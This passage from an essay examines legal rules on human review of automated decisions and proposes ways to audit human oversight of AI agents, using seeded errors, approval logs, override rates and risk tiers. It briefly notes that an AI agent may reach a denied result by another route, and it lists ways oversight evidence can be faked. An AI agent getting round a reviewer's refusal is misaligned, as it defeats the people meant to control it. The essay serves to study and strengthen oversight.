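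The woman in the benefits case would be in a stronger position because her file contains medical evidence, and British law is stricter when a solely automated decision uses health data. The agency would need either her explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a law or contract that makes the decision necessary or authorises it. Without either, the missing proof of human review could make the decision unlawful. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that human review can also be a separate duty, so even if Article 22A does not bar the decision, the agency may still have to show that it reviewed her case.

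None of the guidance is final. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026, and in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft guidance and a call for evidence about AI agents, which closed on 20 November, will both inform a statutory code of practice. The call's questions cover how companies control and record what agents do with personal data (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), including whether their logs would reveal tampering (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

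### Two American rules

California's privacy regulator has written perhaps the clearest definition of a reviewer. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. They do not cover software if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

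Otherwise, the business must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it worked in their case, and usually let them opt out. For many decisions, it can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Unlike an earlier draft, the final version doesn't cover software that is only a key factor in a human's decision, which gives businesses a good reason to appoint a reviewer who fits the definition.

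The rules do not require a business to log each review, but it must write a risk assessment that covers how it will use the output, and keep it for at least five years. Separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. If a business says that its managers analyse every recommendation, the regulator can demand documents, but would ordinarily have to prove a violation before imposing a fine. People whom the software has rejected generally cannot sue under the privacy rules themselves. Those rules apply only to businesses, so the woman could not use them against a public agency.

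A federal agency would instead have to follow M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. This improves on Article 22 because a system with human oversight still counts as high-impact, so an agency can't avoid the memo's requirements by adding someone to click "approve".

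The memo gave agencies until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact in writing, monitor them and train the people who operate them. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable, and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memo doesn't specify what a reviewer must write down. An agency that cannot meet these conditions must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

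The memo is an instruction from one part of the government to another, and courts seldom let outsiders enforce such instructions. The woman's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what a careful agency would do. If the agency had ignored it, the budget office could object, but she would probably still have to prove that the decision about her was unlawful.

### Gates and switches

These rules use "human review" and "human oversight" for two different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system then produces no decision, the person is "in the loop". If the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, they are "on the loop".

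The official in the benefits case is a gate, because the payment continues until someone clicks "approve". If the agency changed the software so that payments stopped at midnight unless an official objected, the same official looking at the same screen would be a switch. Similarly, an engineer is a gate if she must approve each of an AI agent's commands, and a switch if she watches the agent work and can press a button to stop it.

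Approving decisions at a gate and supervising a running system leave different evidence. A gate should produce a record for every decision, even if the record shows only a click. A supervisor may rightly go all day without intervening, so an empty log doesn't show whether they were paying attention. Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening can still be valuable, because the person would have stopped a bad decision. To prove that, someone has to test the supervisor with deliberately planted errors, or at least show that they had the right alerts and the time and power to act.

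Reading logs afterwards and setting limits in advance can both make a system safer, but neither is a review of the individual decision. Someone who reads the logs every Friday can improve next week's decisions but cannot change one that has already taken effect. A limit set in advance, such as forbidding an agent to spend more than £500, lets a person control a whole class of actions without seeing any of them.

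Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person to review a decision before it takes effect, and the EU's AI Act as requiring a person who can effectively intervene in the system or stop it. They argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than someone who approves everything. That seems right, especially given Anthropic's test, in which testers let through most of the dangerous commands. But even a good supervisor would not be enough for an agency to comply with Article 22. If the woman's payments stop at midnight and nobody has looked at her file, the decision is solely automated.

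They also warn against giving both jobs to one person. An official who approves recommendations all day is part of the process and badly placed to notice that the whole process has gone wrong. Where one person must do both, they suggest that someone independent look for patterns across many decisions.

### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Three of its articles deal with human oversight and records.

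Article 14 requires the company that supplies a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

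These logs may contain little about the reviewer. Article 12 mainly concerns spotting risks and monitoring performance, and for most systems it doesn't require a log of who reviewed a result or what they read. The exception is systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, whose logs must name the people who verified each result. Article 14 normally forbids acting on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Those two people are gates, so the Act does not rely only on switches for oversight.

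The six-month minimum is also short. The woman's lawyer asked about the review a year after her payment stopped. An agency that kept its logs only that long would have deleted them by then. It would have obeyed the logging rule but still be unable to demonstrate, as the GDPR expects, that a person had considered her case.

If a regulator asks, the supplier must show that its system meets the Act's requirements. A company that breaks the oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. EU countries decide how far to fine their own public bodies. The Act does not say that a badly supervised decision is invalid. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier for people harmed by high-risk AI to get evidence and prove their claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

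These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, people in the EU who want to challenge a human review must rely mostly on the GDPR and national law.

| Rule | What the reviewer must know | What they must be able to do | What must be on file | If proof is missing |
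|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | All the relevant data | Change the decision | How far, and when, people are involved | The decision may count as solely automated, and is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D (draft guidance) | The system's logic, limits and risks, and the data behind the decision | Change the decision before it takes effect | How the person was involved | The safeguards apply, with stricter limits for health data |
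| California | How to interpret the output, and other relevant information | Change the decision | A risk assessment, but no log of each review | Duties on notice, opt-out or appeal, and access may apply |
| M-25-21 | Enough to operate the system and manage its risks | Oversee the system and intervene | An impact assessment and any waiver | The agency may have to stop using the system |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Reverse the output or stop the system | System logs, for at least six months | Regulators can fine, but the decision may stand |

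### Who should have to prove it?

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is unclear, as when a file records only a login and a click. Suppose an agency has 1,000 such files and officials really considered 500 of them. If challengers must prove that review failed, all 1,000 decisions stand, including the 500 that nobody considered. If the agency must prove that review took place, all 1,000 are overturned, and officials have to redo the 500 they handled properly.

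Which mistake is worse depends on what is at stake. Redoing a decision takes some staff time, while the woman may go months without money. The agency can also avoid having to redo future decisions by keeping better records, but she can't improve the file. These are good reasons to put at least part of the burden of proof on the agency.

The best argument against requiring officials to prove real consideration is that nobody can prove what went on in their own head. Officials will produce whatever documents the courts seem to want, as Australian ministers did when they began recording their reading times. An agency might then spend more effort on proving review than on reviewing, and a careless official who kept tidy files would do better in court than a careful one who didn't.

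A duty to produce evidence would avoid some of this. American tax law already works this way for penalties on individuals. The tax authority must first produce the supervisor's written approval, if the penalty needs one, and the taxpayer can then try to show that it was defective. The milder reading of the Uber ruling is similar, except that it requires more than a signature. Under such a rule, the benefits agency would have to produce the evidence that only it can have, such as the log of pages opened, the recommendation and records of any contact with the woman. The agency would lose if it produced nothing, but if it produced a plausible record, she would have to show why the review was still inadequate.

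Most approvals of an AI agent's work involve no decision about a person, so Article 22 does not apply to them, and the contract between the companies will usually determine what review is required and who must prove it. If a supplier promised that an engineer would approve every change, the customer would ordinarily have to prove that the supplier broke the promise, using records that the supplier controls. The customer could instead negotiate a term, before signing, that treats any change without an agreed record of approval as unapproved.

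## What an oversight audit could require

A contract can require an agreed record of every approval, but an auditor still has to check that the record is true. The auditor might work for a regulator, a customer or the agency's own inspection team. Auditors have an advantage over the woman's lawyer because they can tell the agency what to save before anything goes wrong.

An auditor could reasonably demand seven things. Court rulings or statutes support most of them, and people could fake every one.

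| Requirement | Legal source | Evidence to collect | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named reviewer with power to refuse | *KFC*, where absent members' votes were invalid | Delegations, access rights, a trial refusal | Name someone who never logs in |
| A file of exactly what the reviewer saw | The American rule that courts review "the whole record" | A copy of the screen at the moment of approval, with the prompt and output | Add documents later |
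| Case-specific reasons, fixed before the action takes effect | *Chenery* and *Regents* | Time-stamped reasons that cite facts in the file | Have a language model write them |
| System-logged time and workload | *Carrascalao* and *Bock* | Active time, pages opened, cases per shift | Leave files open unread |
| Disagreement compared with the AI's measured error rate | *Proctor*, where senior reviewers had never disagreed | Override rate, and a random sample that other people decide afresh | Reject good recommendations to meet a quota |
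| Seeded errors | No direct precedent; the EU AI Act's provision on automation bias comes closest | Share caught, and false alarms | Plant easy errors, or warn the reviewers |
| Protected access for the auditor | The order to complete the record in the humanities grants case | Raw logs, private interviews | Hand over a selected extract, or coach staff |

### The reviewer and the file

An auditor can test a reviewer's power to refuse by having the reviewer reject a harmless test case and checking whether the action stops. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends stating when human review is required and whether the reviewer may correct a result, reject it, let the system keep running or stop it. These distinctions matter because an official who can edit a letter announcing the end of a payment may have no way to keep the payment going.

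The auditor should also ask what happens to reviewers who override the AI. Data Protection Report recorded in 2019 that the British regulator wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for doing so. Nevada's plan to investigate every referee who disagreed with its software would fail that test.

An AI agent may get around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. An auditor should therefore trace some refusals through the logs to see whether the agent reached the same result by a different route. The auditor should also check what happens when nobody answers a request. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, calls for an explicit rule, such as asking another approver or ending the task.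 If the software instead approves the action after ten minutes of silence, the action goes ahead without human review.

The same proposal lists what a record of approval should contain: who approved, with what authority, what information they had, what they decided, when, and any changes they made. For high-risk actions, it suggests saving hashes, digital fingerprints that no longer match if someone alters a file. An auditor could use a hash to detect a medical report added to the file after approval, but also needs the log of pages opened to detect a report that was there all along and that nobody opened.

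The information on the screen can change what reviewers approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving reviewers the relevant evidence accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. Unsafe approvals fell further when software combined that evidence into a statement of what the action would lead to, though the size of this second effect is very uncertain. A confident but wrong summary could also cause automation bias, so the paper recommends linking every claim in it to evidence and making every gap visible. In the benefits case, the claim "can walk 400 metres" would link to the page where the doctor wrote 40 metres.

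*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the software sends for review. If an agency sends officials only the cases where the AI is unsure, they won't see the mistakes it makes confidently. The auditor should therefore sample from all decisions, including those that skipped review.

### Reasons, time and disagreement

A language model can write specific, varied reasons with a correct time stamp, so an auditor should look for facts that the reviewer added. A note such as "page 14 has 40 metres, the AI output has 400" is better evidence of human review than a page of fluent prose. The auditor can also ask the reviewer, within a day or two, what would have changed the result.

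*DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires people to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends the same order for approving risky actions in software security.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a recent trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to zero. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the final stage, physicians who had done so were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. This was a laboratory task, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Even so, an auditor should test separately whether reviewers' first judgements are accurate.

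The same trial gives reason not to rely on reviewers to report a failing system. Only 12.5 per cent of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

The auditor should measure reviewers' time and workload from the system's own logs, not from a total that the reviewer certifies. In the *Human review* section of its audit guidance, the British regulator ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time. An auditor can estimate how much time is enough by timing the experienced staff who decide the cases in the random sample afresh.

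Auditors also need that sample to interpret override rates. LatticeFlow AI, a software vendor, lists low override rates as a possible sign of rubber-stamping and short response times as a possible sign of automation bias. Ghanem goes further, saying that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is too strong when errors are rare. If one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, a careful reviewer of 500 cases has about a 60 per cent chance of having nothing to correct.

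When natural errors are rare, an audit can plant some to test reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes periodically giving reviewers wrong proposals and intercepting any they approve. The ICO suggests a variation it calls mystery shopping, in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information, presumably to see whether they hold to their view. The auditor should write the planted errors, preferably by copying past mistakes, and not share the list with the reviewers' managers.

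The audit won't work if the agency chooses what the auditor sees, so the auditor should draw the samples and compare the approval log with a record that the reviewing team doesn't control. If the bank's records show 2,000 stopped payments and the log contains 1,940 approvals, the agency should have to explain the 60 stopped payments with no logged approval.

### One reviewer, 2,000 recommendations

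Suppose a reviewer at the benefits agency handles 2,000 AI recommendations in a 40-hour week. That allows 1.2 minutes for each, assuming no breaks. The reviewer changes 10 of them, an override rate of 0.5 per cent.

The auditor picks 200 of the original recommendations at random. Experienced staff decide those cases without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided, and conclude that 10 of the AI's recommendations were wrong. That 5 per cent error rate suggests about 100 wrong recommendations among all 2,000. Even if all 10 of the reviewer's changes corrected real mistakes, the reviewer caught only about 10 per cent of the errors. The auditor can easily check those 10 changes, and the figure will fall if any of them made a good decision worse.

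With a sample of 200, the 95 per cent interval for the AI's error rate runs from about 3 to 9 per cent, or roughly 55 to 180 wrong recommendations in the week. The reviewer could therefore have caught at most 18 per cent of these errors at the low end of that range, and at most 6 per cent at the high end.

The following week, the auditor seeds 20 errors and the reviewer catches three, or 15 per cent. With only 20 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 36 per cent. If the reviewer had caught 15 out of 100, the interval would run from about 9 to 23 per cent.

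These results are enough to reject the claim that the review catches most of the AI's mistakes. Two different tests produced similar estimates, and the top of the wider range is only 36 per cent. By the central estimate, the week's review reduced wrong decisions from about 100 to 90 at best, so each correction took at least four hours of the reviewer's time.

Ghanem proposes comparing the two tests by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses by the share of seeded errors missed. Here that is 90 per cent divided by 85 per cent, or about 1.06. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the reviewer shares the AI's blind spots or that the seeded errors were too easy. This ratio gives little sign of either, although 20 seeded errors are too few to rule them out.

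The figures do not prove that the reviewer was lazy. Perhaps nobody could check a medical file in 72 seconds, and the agency set the caseload. The page that mattered may also never have appeared on the screen.

The figures also don't prove that the reviewer rubber-stamped the woman's case. The reviewer could have averaged 72 seconds per file while spending ten minutes on hers and glancing at many others. The figures don't measure how much harm the missed errors did. If the 10 corrections prevented the worst mistakes of the week, the review was more useful than its catch rate suggests. "Wrong" here means only that experienced staff disagreed with the AI.

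To look for the cause, the auditor could give the same reviewer 200 cases the next week, at 12 minutes each, with 20 new seeded errors. If the reviewer now catches 15, the caseload was probably the problem, and disciplining the reviewer would be unfair and useless. If the reviewer still catches only three, the auditor should look at the screen and the training.

### Which agent actions need individual approval

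A person who spends 12 minutes on each action can review 200 in a 40-hour week, but a busy AI agent might request that many in a morning. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitoring program that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and treats human attention as a limited resource. If a company has its reviewers check harmless file searches, they will have less attention left for payments.

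Most proposals divide that budget by how much harm a wrong action could do and whether anyone can undo it. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, wants human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor, because a reversible error is only a setback. A company could combine these ideas in four tiers.

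| Kind of action | Examples | Human review | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | Searching ordinary files, drafting a message | A random sample afterwards | Whether the agent could reach sensitive data |
| Moderate harm, possible to undo | Blocking an account for an hour | The agent acts within set limits and tells someone who can cancel; a larger sample afterwards | Whether the limits hold and cancelling works |
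| Serious harm, or impossible to undo | Paying a new supplier, changing login code | A person approves each action first | All seven requirements |
| Changes to the safeguards | Raising a spending limit, switching off logs | A senior named person decides | Who asked for the change, and why |

The second tier resembles a scheme in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that notifies users of an action and gives them a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel it. This only gives users a chance to object, so the auditor should not count silence as approval. Companies can also forbid some actions altogether. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks dangerous actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person.

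Sampling works for the lower tiers because a company can tolerate a few mistakes there. If an auditor checks 300 of 10,000 actions at random and finds nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, but up to 100 of the actions could still be bad. That would be a nuisance if they were misfiled notes, but could ruin the company if they were payments to fraudsters. Sampling also finds mistakes only after they happen, which is of little use if nobody can undo them.

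There is a case for letting an agent take some serious actions alone when there is no time to ask a person. During a cyberattack, Ghanem would let an agent disconnect an important computer from the network without approval if the company had already tested that it could restore the machine automatically.

Reversibility should be judged from the affected person's position. The agency can restart the woman's payment with one click, but that does not undo a month in which she could not pay her rent. Where a law requires a person to review each decision, the agency cannot move her case to a lower tier even if the decision is reversible.

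Sorting actions one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Hsu and colleagues note that several agents can do together what none could do alone. For example, one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. The reviewer should therefore approve the whole plan and see the earlier steps whenever the agent asks for something new. Auditors can check this by tracing some completed tasks from start to finish.

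People will also disagree about which tier an action belongs in. Reviewers who rated 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A company should write down examples for each tier in advance, and the auditor should check whether two people put the same actions in the same tiers. The auditor should also look for serious actions in the lower tiers, since a manager in a hurry has a reason to call them routine.

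Ghanem predicts that when an agent takes very many actions, letting it work within limits and checking a sample will catch more errors than having a person approve each action. The prediction is plausible and fits Anthropic's finding that testers missed dangerous commands more often late in long sessions. But that test didn't include sampling, and Ghanem presents the prediction as a hypothesis that still needs an experiment.

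### Which court rules an auditor should not copy

American judges are reluctant to let anyone question officials about their thinking because of the separation of powers, the principle that one branch of government should not intrude on another's work. That principle does not bind an auditor that a company, customer or legislature has appointed to find out how reviewers work.

Reviewers also forget individual cases, but an auditor can mostly avoid this problem by asking soon after the approval and asking about the reviewer's usual practice. Admissions about usual practice decided several of the bulk-review cases, so an auditor should seek them.

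An auditor should not adopt the presumption of regularity either, because it assumes that reviewers did their job, which is what the audit is meant to test.

Courts also test whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was correct, so an auditor should count wrong decisions that a judge would have to uphold. The auditor needs to report accuracy and legality separately, so that a good result on one doesn't hide a bad result on the other.

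An auditor can also look beyond the agency's record and begin without a complaint. The auditor can sample decisions to continue payments as well as to stop them, and can rerun a case through the AI to see whether the recommendation changes.

An auditor should reject justifications written after the decision, for the same reasons courts do. The auditor should also follow judicial practice by showing a reviewer the evidence and listening to the answer before reporting that the reviewer rubber-stamped cases.

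### Cost, surveillance and paperwork

If experienced staff need half an hour for each of the 200 cases in the worked example, the sample takes 100 hours, two and a half times as long as the week of review it tests. An agency could not do that every week, but doing it once a year would take about 5 per cent of one full-time reviewer's annual hours. If twenty reviewers used the same AI on similar cases, they could share one sample, which would take about 0.25 per cent of their combined hours. Each reviewer would still need to be tested with separate seeded errors.

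The larger cost may come from what the audit finds. If proper review takes 12 minutes a case, the agency needs ten reviewers where it had one, and loses much of what it saved by using the AI. The audit is not to blame for that, because the agency had promised a review that it was not paying for.

Surveillance of staff is a more serious objection. A log of every page opened and every pause lets a manager watch people all day. The reviewer in the example could lose their job over a 15 per cent catch rate even though the agency allowed only 72 seconds a case. Hsu and colleagues accept that these measures need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, but do not specify either.

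A reasonable start would be to tell reviewers that the agency uses seeded errors, report results for whole teams, and delete detailed logs of reviewers' activity after a fixed period unless a dispute is open. Managers should see individual results only after the auditor has confirmed that the caseload was manageable and that there were enough seeded errors to assess one person. This weakens individual responsibility, which matters to supporters of the signature. But Almog's experiment suggests that watching individuals closely can make decisions worse.

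Defensive paperwork is harder to prevent. If auditors reward long explanations, reviewers will produce them, probably with a language model. The best protection is to collect most evidence automatically and ask reviewers to write only a line or two about what they checked. Auditors should also be willing to drop requirements. If reviewers who write more don't catch more seeded errors, the agency can stop asking for the extra writing.

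Auditors should also count wrongly refused actions. In the experiment on agent approvals, people who saw the statement of consequences approved slightly fewer harmless requests than people who saw a log. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* rightly concludes that an approval screen has not succeeded if it reduces unsafe approvals only by making people reject everything.

### Published proposals for checking oversight

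Official bodies increasingly accept that having a person present proves little. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes a British parliamentary committee that said so in September 2026. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. IMDA wants organisations to audit human oversight regularly to check that it stays effective.

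Proposals from 2026 and the British regulator's audit guidance differ in what they would accept as evidence.

| Proposal | Main evidence | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Approval logs and seeded errors | Which patterns in the logs show careful review |
| Ghanem | Seeded errors, and overrides compared with the AI's error rate | What catch rate is good enough |
| Gaube and colleagues | A written account of who monitors, decides and intervenes, judged by whether harm falls | How to measure harm that did not happen |
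| ICO | A log of overrides with reasons, caseloads and a test plan | What error rate is acceptable |

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set the most demanding standard by judging oversight on whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. People ultimately want this from oversight, but serious harm may be too rare to measure. Their template is more immediately useful. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. An auditor could find this in an afternoon without logs.

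Ghanem's measures come closest to the worked example, since they compare what reviewers change with what they should have changed. Neither these measures nor those of Hsu and colleagues have had a field trial. The Hsu paper is a working draft by a group that includes a former acting head of the US national bank regulator. It suggests three levels of assurance, in which a company describes its own controls, tests them itself, or has an independent assessor test them. Even at the highest level, the assessor would need approval logs from the company's real operations, because laboratory tests cannot show how its staff behave in their day-to-day work.

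Their most useful idea is to classify a system by how people actually supervise it, rather than by its settings. If the logs consistently show people approving actions by reflex, a system that supposedly needs approval for every important action would move to a category for agents that do the whole task and ask for help only when they are unsure. The company could keep using the system if the law and its contracts allowed that, but it would have to stop telling customers that a person approves each action.
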